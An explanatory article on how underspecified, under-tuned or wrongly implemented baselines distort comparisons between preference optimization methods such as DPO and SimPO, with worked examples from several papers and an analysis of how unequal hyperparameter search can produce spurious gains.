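# Underspecified baselines in preference optimization research and how they distort comparisons between methods

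## What a baseline is and what has to be said about it

Preference optimization is a stage in the training of language models. In it, developers adjust a model so that it gives the kind of answer that people, or AI systems standing in for people, prefer. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for this stage, and they nearly always argue for a new one by comparison. They train one model with the new method and another with an older method, score both, and report the difference. The older method is the baseline. (Sometimes the baseline is simply the model before any preference training.)

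A reported gain depends on the baseline's score as much as on the new method's. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced the method of that name and reported a gain of up to 6.4 points over an older method, DPO, on a widely used benchmark (21.5 against 15.1). If DPO's score were three points too low, nearly half of that gain would be an artefact.

A baseline is underspecified when its description leaves out something a reader would need to reproduce its score. The details that might be missing depend on how the methods work, so an explanation of the methods comes first.

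### From imitation to preferences

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it to imitate example answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Afterwards the model answers questions instead of continuing them. But SFT doesn't show it bad answers to avoid.

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one that a labeller preferred (the chosen response) and one that the labeller did not (the rejected response). The labeller may be a person, a language model or a reward model.

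A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that gives each response a single number. Developers fit it to preference pairs, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward. The formula is then

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

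where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards counts. Adding ten to both changes nothing.

Early work on human feedback trained models against such rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, clipping each update to limit sudden changes in the policy. The expected results come from a value function, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as an additional copy of the model that predicts the value at each token. A penalty also discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen copy of the starting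 model, called the reference policy. A PPO run therefore involves up to four networks, each with its own settings, and a PPO baseline can go wrong in any of them.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same goal as PPO: to maximize reward, minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. To solve for the reward, it helps to name the log-ratio of a response: the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference policy, or $\Delta(y)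 = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\Delta(y) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimize directly on preference pairs, with $\pi_\theta$ as the model in training and $\Delta_\theta$ as its log-ratio:

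$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as the first term increases relative to the second, which can happen even while both responses become less likely.

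DPO measures change from the reference policy. If training starts from that policy, both log-ratios are initially zero and every pair contributes the same loss, $\log 2$. The loss has no separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the limit is implicit in the use of the reference model. The reference policy is normally the SFT model. In one of their experiments, on dialogues released by Anthropic, Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model available, so they made one by fine-tuning a general model on only the chosen responses. Two DPO runs on identical pairs can therefore measure change from different reference policies.

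The parameter $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy before a pair has little further effect on training. Each pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap in log-ratios widens. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to about 0.27 at a gap of 10. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls that far at a gap of 2. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference policy than a large one does. Spread over a response of several hundred tokens, a gap of 10 amounts to a slight change at each token.

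The learning rate is the size of the step the optimizer takes at each update. It does not appear in the loss, which may be why it is so easy to leave out of a description. Yet DPO's early success depended on it. DPO came out in May 2023, but by Lambert's account no model of clear impact used it until that autumn, when the developers of Zephyr and Tülu 2 succeeded with lower learning rates. Anyone who had compared a new method with DPO that summer, at the wrong learning rate, would have beaten a baseline that nobody yet knew how to tune.

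### SimPO and other variants

DPO soon changed sides, from new method to baseline. A DPO variant is a method that alters DPO's loss or its pipeline, and SimPO is one of the best known:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

*RainbowPO* (2024) lists three departures from DPO here: length normalization, a margin, and the absence of a reference model.

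Length normalization divides a response's log-probability by $|y|$, its number of tokens. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so longer responses score lower even when their average per token is the same. At an average of −1 per token, a 100-token response scores −100 and a 200-token response scores −200. Without normalization, training on a pair whose chosen response is longer inflates the probability of long text. Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the division. The benchmark score of a model built from Mistral-7B dropped from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model produced long, repetitive answers.

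The margin $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen response must score above the rejected one. At the values the SimPO team used for that model, $\beta = 2.0$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, the logistic function reaches one half only when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.8 higher than the rejected response's.

SimPO drops the reference policy, which saves memory and time but also removes the explicit constraint that keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that their models stayed near it anyway, and gave a small learning rate as one of the reasons. The learning rate in SimPO therefore helps limit how far the model moves, as $\beta$ and the reference policy do in DPO.

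The letter $\beta$ means different things in the DPO and SimPO formulas. In DPO it multiplies a sum over the whole response, and in SimPO an average per token. Meng and colleagues searched values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and recommended 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. Using the same $\beta$ for both methods would therefore make the comparison unfair, even though it sounds fair.

Three other variants appear often as baselines:

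- IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that pulls the gap in log-ratios towards a fixed target, so that the gap does not grow without end.
- KTO needs no pairs: it takes single responses marked good or bad and compares each one's log-ratio with a reference point based on the policy's average drift.
- ORPO merges SFT and preference training into one stage, adding to the SFT loss a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, with no reference policy.

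### How a method gets its score

A task like "write a helpful reply" has no answer key, so researchers compare responses. They give a set of prompts to the trained model and to an opponent, and a judge picks the better response to each. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's response. Because human judging is slow and costly, the judge is now usually a language model, called an LLM judge. LLM judges have known weaknesses, including a bias toward long answers.

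Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge their models' summaries against human-written ones. DPO won about 61 percent of the time and PPO, the baseline, won 57 percent, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is).

Later papers rely on two public benchmarks. One of them, AlpacaEval 2, consists of 805 questions from five datasets and uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. It gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. The adjustment can be large. In Meng and colleagues' table of leading models, Claude 3 Opus, which had the shortest answers, went from a raw win rate of 29.1 percent to a length-controlled one of 40.5, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had the longest, went only from 33.2 to 34.4. An "AlpacaEval 2 score" not labeled raw or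 length-controlled is therefore ambiguous by as much as the gains that papers report.

Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving queries. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, but the opponent is an older GPT-4, so percentages on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. Benchmark documentation often calls the opponent the "baseline model", which is different from a paper's baseline method. The opponent stays the same for every method under test, so a weak opponent raises all the scores.

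### What fixes a baseline

Twelve items together determine the number that a baseline receives.

1. Starting checkpoint: the exact weights from which training begins, and the reference policy if it is a different model. Some of the SimPO experiments start from released chat models whose makers have not disclosed the earlier training. Meng and colleagues point out that these models may have had SFT only or a full round of human feedback.
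2. Data and labeller: the prompts, the model that wrote the responses, and whoever or whatever chose between them. In the same experiments the team kept the prompts of a public dataset, UltraFeedback, but had the starting model write five new responses to each. A small reward model, PairRM, then scored the five, and the best and worst became the pair. "Trained on UltraFeedback" could mean this or the original responses.
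3. Exact loss, with every normalization and added term. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, print a SimPO formula with no division by length, because an earlier paragraph defines all probabilities as length-normalized unless marked otherwise. The convention is sound, but a reader who copied only the formula would train a different and much worse method.
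4. Learning rate, along with the optimizer, warm-up and schedule. Rafailov and colleagues used the RMSprop optimizer and raised the rate from zero to one millionth over 150 steps. Optimizers vary too: the original KTO experiments used RMSprop, and the SimPO team reran KTO with Adam.
5. β, and any setting peculiar to the method, such as SimPO's γ. The paper also has to state what the symbol multiplies. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that in some codebases "beta" is the weight on the preference part of the loss, which is another quantity altogether.
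6. Batch size, the number of pairs behind each update. Rafailov and colleagues used 64, Meng and colleagues 128. On 64,000 pairs, that is the difference between 1,000 updates and 500.
7. Epochs, the number of passes through the data.
8. Rule for choosing the reported run. A team may report the last checkpoint or the best, and may pick the best on held-out data or on the benchmark itself.
9. Number of seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, and a score from one seed carries no information about how much luck went into it.
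10. Software version: the training library, down to the release or commit.
11. Sampling settings for the responses that the judge reads. For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the model. For Arena-Hard they always took the most probable token.
12. Judge: the dated model version, the wording of its instructions, and the order of the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues named the version, printed the instructions and randomized the order.

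The items do not matter equally, and how much each can change a score has to be found by experiment. Still, the phrase "standard settings" cannot replace the list. DPO, for example, has no standard value of $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues gave a default of 0.1 but used 0.5 for summarization in the same paper, and Lambert holds that the best value depends on the model and the data.

### Three separate faults

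A baseline may be underspecified, under-tuned or wrongly implemented, and critics of a comparison often treat these as one problem. To see the difference, suppose a team compares its new method with DPO, and that DPO would score 20 percent if it were correctly implemented, given as wide a hyperparameter search as the new method, and trained from the team's checkpoint on its data.

In the first version of the story, the team searches twenty settings for each method, its code is correct, and DPO gets its 20 percent. But the paper states only that the team trained DPO "following common practice". The baseline's only fault is that it is underspecified. The comparison is fair, but readers can't confirm that.

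Now suppose the team publishes all twelve items and working code. It tried twenty settings of its own method but ran DPO only once, with a learning rate borrowed from a project that used a different model, and DPO scored 15. Anyone who repeats the run will also get 15. This baseline is under-tuned, meaning that the team ran it with worse settings than a comparable search would have found. Full disclosure lets a reader notice the problem but does not fix it.

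In the last version, the team again publishes everything and gives DPO the same twenty settings, but the baseline is implemented incorrectly. Unknown to the team, a bug in the training library loads the raw pretrained model as the reference policy instead of the SFT model. The best DPO run scores 15. A rerun with the same software gives exactly 15 again, which would make the faulty result seem correct. To find the bug, somebody has to read the code or rewrite the loss from scratch.

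The three faults also affect a comparison differently. Under-tuning lowers the baseline's score, which makes the new method look better than it should. A bug often does the same, but it could also raise the score. Underspecification does not bias the score in either direction, but it hides the other two faults, because a reader who does not know the learning rate or the library cannot check whether either was wrong.

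It is often hard to tell why a baseline performs badly. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly released PPO model from a well-known source but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they drew 128 responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The released model may have done poorly because of bad settings, faulty code or a mismatch in how they prompted it, but its score alone is not enough to tell which.

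## What preference optimization papers say about their baselines

PPO was the first important baseline in this literature. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with it on three tasks. They described the PPO runs in fairly good detail for the smallest task and in much less detail for the other two.

### PPO in the original DPO paper

The smallest task in "Direct Preference Optimization" was to have GPT-2-large turn the opening words of a film review into a positive review. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure how much reward each method gained and how far it moved from the reference policy. They ran PPO with a reward model learned from preference pairs, and also with the classifier itself as the reward, an advantage that DPO did not have. For the classifier version, they used both a public library's implementation with default settings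 and their own, which normalized the rewards and had further-tuned hyperparameters. They tried four limits on PPO's drift from the reference policy and four values of DPO's $\beta$. DPO gained the most reward at every distance from the reference policy.

PPO received at least as much attention as DPO in this paper, but the team don't list the settings they tried when they tuned PPO further. The appendix gives the batch size for each PPO step, 1,024 samples, but not the learning rate.

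For summarization, DPO and PPO started from the same public SFT model, built on GPT-J. The DPO paper lists DPO's settings and notes that $\beta$ was not meaningfully tuned, so the result might understate what DPO could do. It gives no learning rate, batch size, drift limit or training length for the PPO run. DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was four points higher than PPO's, but that lead depends on a PPO run that nobody could repeat from the paper.

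The DPO paper also compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, and human raters preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54 percent of the time when the prompt asked for concision, but only 47 percent when it did not. The main results use the concision prompt because its verdicts were closer to those of the human raters. The same two models were then tested on news articles, where DPO led by 36 percent to 26. This is useful evidence about a new kind of text but not a second test of PPO, because any weakness in the one PPO run would carry over.

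For dialogue, the team reported no PPO run of their own. They tested a released PPO model instead, and it failed to beat the base model. A footnote gives the released model's name, which ends in "6B", for six billion parameters, while the base model had 2.8 billion. A limit of PPO itself is an unlikely explanation for the failure, because the released model was about twice the size of the base model, which had no preference training.

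Rafailov and colleagues gave two reasons for using best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO in dialogue: their summarization results, and the fact that both methods optimize the same reward function. An advantage of best-of-128 is that it involves no reinforcement learning that could go wrong. But PPO might not have optimized the reward equally well, and the summarization results came from a different task, model and reward model. The abstract states that DPO matches or improves on existing methods in dialogue, although that comparison included only the stand-in for PPO. The team disclosed all of this, and other teams later revisited the comparison.

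### DPO and its variants in the SimPO paper

A year later, Meng and colleagues left a comparison between SimPO and PPO to future work, noting that other studies had already compared PPO with DPO. They compared SimPO with DPO and seven other offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of responses collected in advance. They used four setups, starting both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B once from an SFT model they had trained themselves ("Base") and once from a released chat model ("Instruct").

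"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" is unusually direct about its baselines. It says that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning, "potentially leading to suboptimal baseline results", and that every method in its own comparison was tuned thoroughly. The researchers searched four learning rates for each method (3e-7, 5e-7, 6e-7 and 1e-6). After preliminary experiments, they used a batch size of 128 and one epoch for all methods. The remaining settings differed by method.

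| Method | Values searched | Combinations | With four learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 3 | 12 |
| KTO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 3 | 12 |
| CPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 3 | 12 |
| IPO | τ: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 4 | 16 |
| ORPO | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 4 | 16 |
| RRHF | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 10.0 | 4 | 16 |
| R-DPO | α: four values; β: three | 12 | 48 |
| SLiC-HF | two settings, four values each | 16 | 64 |
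| SimPO | β: 2.0, 2.5; γ: 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 12 | 48 |

The last column assumes that the team tried every value with every learning rate, which they do not state. If they did, SimPO had four times as many chances as DPO to find a good run. But the count can't fully explain SimPO's lead, because R-DPO had as many combinations as SimPO and SLiC-HF had more, yet SimPO beat both on length-controlled win rate in all four setups.

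Some of Meng and colleagues' choices favored the baselines. For the Llama-3 Base setup, they tested five sampling temperatures on the DPO model and used the best one for every method. They started ORPO from the SFT model, although it can train without one, because it scored better that way. Their DPO baseline beat IPO, KTO and ORPO on length-controlled win rate in every setup. They concluded that many DPO variants have no measurable advantage over DPO itself, which a weak DPO baseline would have hidden.

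The SimPO paper lists the best $\beta$, $\gamma$ and learning rate for SimPO in each setup, but only the search ranges for the baselines. A reader can rerun SimPO from the paper but would have to repeat the whole search to rerun DPO. The reader also can't tell whether DPO did best at the edge of its range, which would suggest that a better value may lie outside it.

SimPO's best learning rates in the four setups were 3e-7, 5e-7, 6e-7 and 1e-6, which are exactly the four values that the team searched. This may be a coincidence, or the list may have come from SimPO's own tuning, in which case it suited SimPO better than the other methods. The paper doesn't explain where the values came from.

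In July 2024 the SimPO team added new results for the Llama-3 Instruct setup, using a stronger reward model to label preferences. They ran SimPO with $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, far outside the ranges in the table, but gave no new search range for SimPO and no settings for the other methods. SimPO led DPO by 53.7 to 48.2 on length-controlled win rate, and the two tied at 47.5 on raw win rate. If DPO's search stayed within the old range while SimPO's went well beyond it, some of the 5.5-point lead could be due to tuning.

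### Two later papers

By 2025 SimPO had itself become a baseline. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) proposed training a model with DPO or SimPO, then going back to the starting model and training it with DPO, using the first trained model as the reference policy. They tested this on the Base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They searched in two stages. For DPO, they first fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 1.0, then tried the two best values with four more learning rates each, for a total of 15 runs. For SimPO, they started with the same two-by-six grid as Meng and colleagues and then followed the same procedure, for a total of 20 runs. Unlike Meng and colleagues, they reported the best settings for the baselines as well as for their own method.

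Readers can therefore check whether the best values were at the edge of the search range. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.005 for both Base models, the lowest value Pan and colleagues tried and half the lowest in the SimPO paper. SimPO's best $\beta$ was 2.5 in all four setups, the higher of the two values tried. Both baselines might have scored better with a wider search. The models differ from those in the SimPO paper, so this does not prove that the earlier DPO baseline was under-tuned, but it does show that a search from 0.01 to 0.1 can miss a better value.

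Pre-DPO also takes more training than its baselines, since it needs a trained model before its own training starts. To account for this, Pan and colleagues trained DPO for two epochs instead of one on the Llama models. DPO then scored 11.0 on the Base version and 35.2 on the Instruct version, against 12.5 and 39.3 for Pre-DPO. Extra training time therefore doesn't explain Pre-DPO's advantage, at least at the settings they used. They did not report a separate hyperparameter search for the two-epoch runs.

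*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret. They introduced RMiPO, a relative of SimPO that sets the margin $\gamma$ separately for each preference pair, and compared it with ten other methods in the same four setups as the SimPO paper. They said they tuned each baseline extensively within its recommended range and reported its best performance.

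Their results table contains 56 AlpacaEval 2 scores for the starting models and six older methods, including DPO and SimPO. All 56 match the scores in the SimPO paper to the tenth of a point. Separate training runs would not agree so closely, because models sample their answers at random and Meng and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single win rate at about one point. So the older rows very probably come from the SimPO paper. Reusing published scores is common and often reasonable, but neither the table nor the surrounding text cites a source. A reader would take the sentence about extensive tuning to cover every row, though it may have been meant only for the four newer methods.

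If the older scores date from 2024, RMiPO's gains over them include any effect of changes in hardware, software or evaluation since then. Such effects could matter on the Mistral Base setup, where RMiPO leads SimPO by only 0.8 points. The training data are also unclear, because "UltraFeedback" in the main text could mean, for the Instruct setups, either the original pairs or new ones built from its prompts. In the Llama-3 Instruct setup, RMiPO scored 49.1 and SimPO 44.7, but SimPO had already risen from 44.7 to 53.7 with a different labeller and new settings. The comparison is fair only if RMiPO was trained on the same pairs as the SimPO model in the table.

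The next table shows what each of the four papers reports about one of its baselines, for each of the twelve items that determine a baseline's score. The papers are hand-picked, so the table can show patterns but not how common they are. Liao and colleagues put further experimental details in appendices, so a gap in the last column means that the item is missing from their main text.

| Item | PPO for summarization, Rafailov and colleagues | DPO, Meng and colleagues | DPO, Pan and colleagues | DPO, Liao and colleagues (main text) |
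|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Stated | Stated | Stated | Inherited |
| Data and labeller | Human labels stated; training of reward model missing | Stated | Stated | Dataset named; labeller missing |
| Loss | Stated in general form | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Learning rate and optimizer | Missing | Range and optimizer stated; chosen rate missing | Rate stated; optimizer missing | Missing |
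| β or drift limit | Missing | Range stated; chosen value missing | Stated; range adapted from Meng and colleagues | "Recommended" range, no values |
| Batch size | Missing | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Epochs | Missing | Stated | Stated | Missing |
| Rule for choosing the run | Missing | "Best performance"; measure missing | "Optimal"; measure missing | "Best performance"; measure missing |
| Number of seeds | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
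| Software version | Library only | Library only | Library only | Library only |
| Sampling settings | Stated | Stated, partly inherited | Inherited | Missing |
| Judge | Stated, with instructions | Stated | Model named, no date | Missing for AlpacaEval 2 |

None of the papers in this set reports the number of training seeds or the library version. The measure used to rank runs, missing from the eighth row, is just as important, because if a team tries 15 or 48 runs and ranks them by benchmark score, the winning score includes some luck. The three later papers all give the batch size, but only Pan and colleagues give the learning rate of the DPO run behind the reported score.

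### How inherited settings spread

A setting is inherited when a team takes it from an earlier paper instead of searching for it. One example is the sampling temperature of 0.7 that the developers of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, used on AlpacaEval in 2023. Meng and colleagues adopted it for the Mistral Base setup in their SimPO paper and chose other temperatures for their other setups. Pan and colleagues then cited the SimPO paper and used 0.7 for all of their Llama and Qwen models. None of the three papers includes a test of whether 0.7 suits those two model families.

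Inherited search ranges are less obvious, because the team does run a search and can truthfully report one. *Pre-DPO*, by Pan and colleagues, takes its SimPO grid from Meng and colleagues, who first used it on pairs from UltraFeedback and on pairs labelled by PairRM. For their Instruct models, Pan and colleagues labelled the pairs with a different reward model, ArmoRM. When Meng and colleagues switched to ArmoRM in July 2024, they ran SimPO at $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, but the inherited grid stops at $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.6$.

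DPO beat SimPO in both of these Instruct setups, 36.3 to 33.8 and 52.2 to 51.7, although SimPO had clearly won on the Base models. Pan and colleagues suggest that the chosen and rejected responses in the new pairs differ less in length, so SimPO's length normalization has less to correct. That is plausible, but an outdated grid could produce the same reversal. A few SimPO runs at $\beta = 10$ would help separate the two explanations. They would also help in judging Pre-DPO's gains over SimPO, which were only 1.2 and 2.9 points in these setups.

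Papers can copy baseline scores from one another as well as settings, and any errors are copied too. For the Llama-3 Base setup, Meng and colleagues reported AlpacaEval 2 results for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO in a main table and a detailed table, which assign the same three pairs of scores to different methods. In the main table, CPO has a length-controlled win rate of 10.8 and SLiC-HF has 12.3, while in the detailed table CPO has 12.3 and SLiC-HF has 12.1. The detailed table is probably correct, because it lists very long answers beside the 12.3, and CPO's answers are long in the other setups too. Liao and colleagues report the main table's scores, so if those are wrong, their baseline score for CPO repeats the error.

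Repetition also makes a number look better established than it is. Someone who finds DPO at 15.1 on Mistral-7B in two papers, two years apart, might reasonably think that two teams had measured it. If the second team copied the number, only the first team measured it, and that team never published the winning settings from its search.

### The case for the authors

Most of these omissions have ordinary causes. Conferences limit the length of a paper's main text, so authors move settings to an appendix and may leave out those that seem routine. All three of the later teams released their code, which can fill some gaps, but readers then have to work out which configuration produced which score.

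Computing time is a stronger defense. Liao and colleagues measured about 6 hours of training for one SimPO run and nearly 8 for DPO, on four A800 graphics processors. The full grid in the SimPO paper contains 244 combinations per setup, or 976 across its four setups. At six to eight hours each, those runs would take eight to eleven months on the same hardware, before any judging. Meng and colleagues had eight faster processors and may well have skipped many combinations. Even so, few university groups could repeat such a search for every new method. The two-stage search in *Pre-DPO* is a sensible compromise, since it reduces SimPO's 48 combinations to 20 runs.

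Another argument for using published settings is that a team tuning a rival's method has little reason to keep searching once its own method is ahead. With published values, the team doesn't decide when to stop. Shared setups also let readers compare results across papers. Meng and colleagues encouraged others to adopt theirs "for better and fairer comparisons of different algorithms".

The argument is most convincing when the values come from a method's own developers, who had every reason to find good ones. This is true of SimPO's settings in the SimPO paper but not of DPO's range, because the people who chose that range were proposing a competitor. Good values also depend on the model and the data. SimPO's best learning rate varied more than threefold across the four setups, and its best $\gamma$ was 1.6 when training started from the team's own Mistral SFT model but 0.3 from the released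 Mistral chat model. Anyone who used the first $\gamma$ in the second setup could cite the SimPO paper for it, yet would be running SimPO with more than five times the margin its developers found best there.

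## How unequal tuning can produce a gain that is not there

Meng and colleagues searched up to 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and up to 12 for DPO. If scores vary between combinations, the method with more tries will usually get the higher best score, even when neither method is better. Many comparisons are more unequal than this one. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that researchers commonly compare the best run of a new method, found by grid search, with a baseline run at one fixed set of default settings.

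### The expected best of n tries

Suppose a team picks $n$ settings at random, trains a model with each, and reports the best score. Write $F(v)$ for the probability that a single randomly chosen setting scores $v$ or less. The best of the $n$ scores is $v$ or less only if all of them are, which has probability $F(v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1,\dots,V_n)\big] = \int v \, d\big(F(v)^n\big).$$

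The expected highest of $n$ scores rises with $n$ as long as the scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\mu + \sigma m_n$, where $m_n$ is the average largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This average is about 1.16 for five draws and 1.95 for 24.

Now take two methods that are exactly equally good. For both, scores over settings are normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 3.

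| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 23.5 |
| 12 | 24.9 |
| 24 | 25.8 |
| 48 | 26.7 |

If the team runs the baseline once, with default settings that are no better than randomly chosen ones, and reports the best of 24 runs of its own method, it should expect a gain of 5.8 points. Giving the baseline five tries reduces the expected gain to 2.4 points. Neither gain reflects any difference between the methods. These numbers of tries are realistic, since Ahrabian and colleagues searched five values of $\beta$ for DPO and 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, in addition to the same learning rates and epochs for both.

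The false gain also appears often. If all 29 runs are independent draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the "new" method, which has 24 of them, wins 83 percent of the time. If the baseline has only one run, the "new" method wins 96 percent of the time. These odds do not depend on the scores being normally distributed.

The three-point spread is an assumption, but settings do matter in practice. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports DPO settings that left a model worse than the SFT checkpoint it started from. If the scores reflect real quality, the best of the 24 models is better than the default one and is the right choice for anyone who wants a good chatbot. The mistake is to credit the new loss function with an improvement that came from the hyperparameter search.

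### Estimating the curve from real runs

A team that has tried many settings already has the data to show how its best score depends on the number of tries. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected validation performance of the best model against the tuning budget. (Validation data are examples held back for choosing between runs, separate from the test data.) Given $N$ scores sorted from worst to best, $v_{(1)}$ to $v_{(N)}$, their estimate for a search of $n$ tries is

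$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_{(j)} \left[\left(\frac{j}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the $j$-th score is the highest of $n$ draws. With scores of 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25, the estimate is 20 for one draw (the average) and 21.9 for two.

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a neural network on a sentiment classification task, giving each 50 tuning tries. Logistic regression had the higher expected score below about ten tries, and the network did above that. Two teams reporting honestly would have reached opposite conclusions if one had made five tries and the other 50.

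The estimate draws runs with replacement, so it can pick the same run twice, which cannot raise the maximum. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate is therefore too low on average for any search of more than one try, and gives a correction that counts only sets of $n$ different runs. With this correction, the five scores above give 22.4 for two tries. The bias can also reverse a ranking. In one of the paper's simulations, with 25 runs per model, the average curve ranked the worse of two text classifiers higher for searches of 20 to 25 tries.

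A curve based on few runs is also noisy. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took different samples of 25 runs from the same two classifiers and got contradictory answers about whether one ever overtook the other. They derived confidence bands that contain the whole curve with a stated probability, and tentatively suggested calling the evidence strong only where two methods' bands stay separate over a substantial stretch.

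### When the tries are not independent

The formulas above require independent random draws, but preference optimization papers mostly use grids. Neighbouring points on a grid tend to get similar scores, and Mahadik and colleagues could summarize their scores with a smooth surface over the learning rate and $\beta$. A search over 24 related settings therefore gives fewer than 24 independent chances at a high score. If every pair of scores within a search had a correlation of 0.5, the expected gains in the example would shrink from 5.8 to 4.1 points and from 2.4 to 1.7 points.

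The formula does not apply to adaptive searches. Pan and colleagues chose their second round of DPO settings after seeing scores from the first, so their 15 runs are not 15 random draws. Readers also need to know where the tries fall, because a fine grid in the wrong region won't include a good setting however many tries it contains.

The normal distribution also has no upper limit, so the expected best score in the example would keep rising with more tries, whereas real methods have a ceiling. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 models with random settings on each of three tasks, none of them preference training. Near the best settings, average performance fell off quadratically, with normally distributed noise from the random seed. On a surface like that, a search soon reaches the flat region around the optimum, and any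 further gains come mostly from lucky seeds. The advantage of tuning over a single default run could still be large, but the advantage of 24 tries over five might well be smaller than 2.4 points.

### Three meanings of a fair comparison

Researchers who call a comparison fair may mean that both methods had the same settings, the same number of tries or the same computing time.

Using the same settings makes it easy to see what changed between two runs, but a value that suits one method can make another perform worse. SimPO's $\beta$, for example, is on a different scale from DPO's. The main text of *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a study of 20 versions of DPO, lists one learning rate and one $\beta$, 0.1.

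*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows how much unequal tuning can matter in pretraining. The best weight decay (a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero) was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, the usual baseline. Tuning only the learning rate in an AdamW recipe that many optimizer papers had used made training up to twice as fast. Several of those papers had claimed a twofold speedup for a new optimizer, but no other optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

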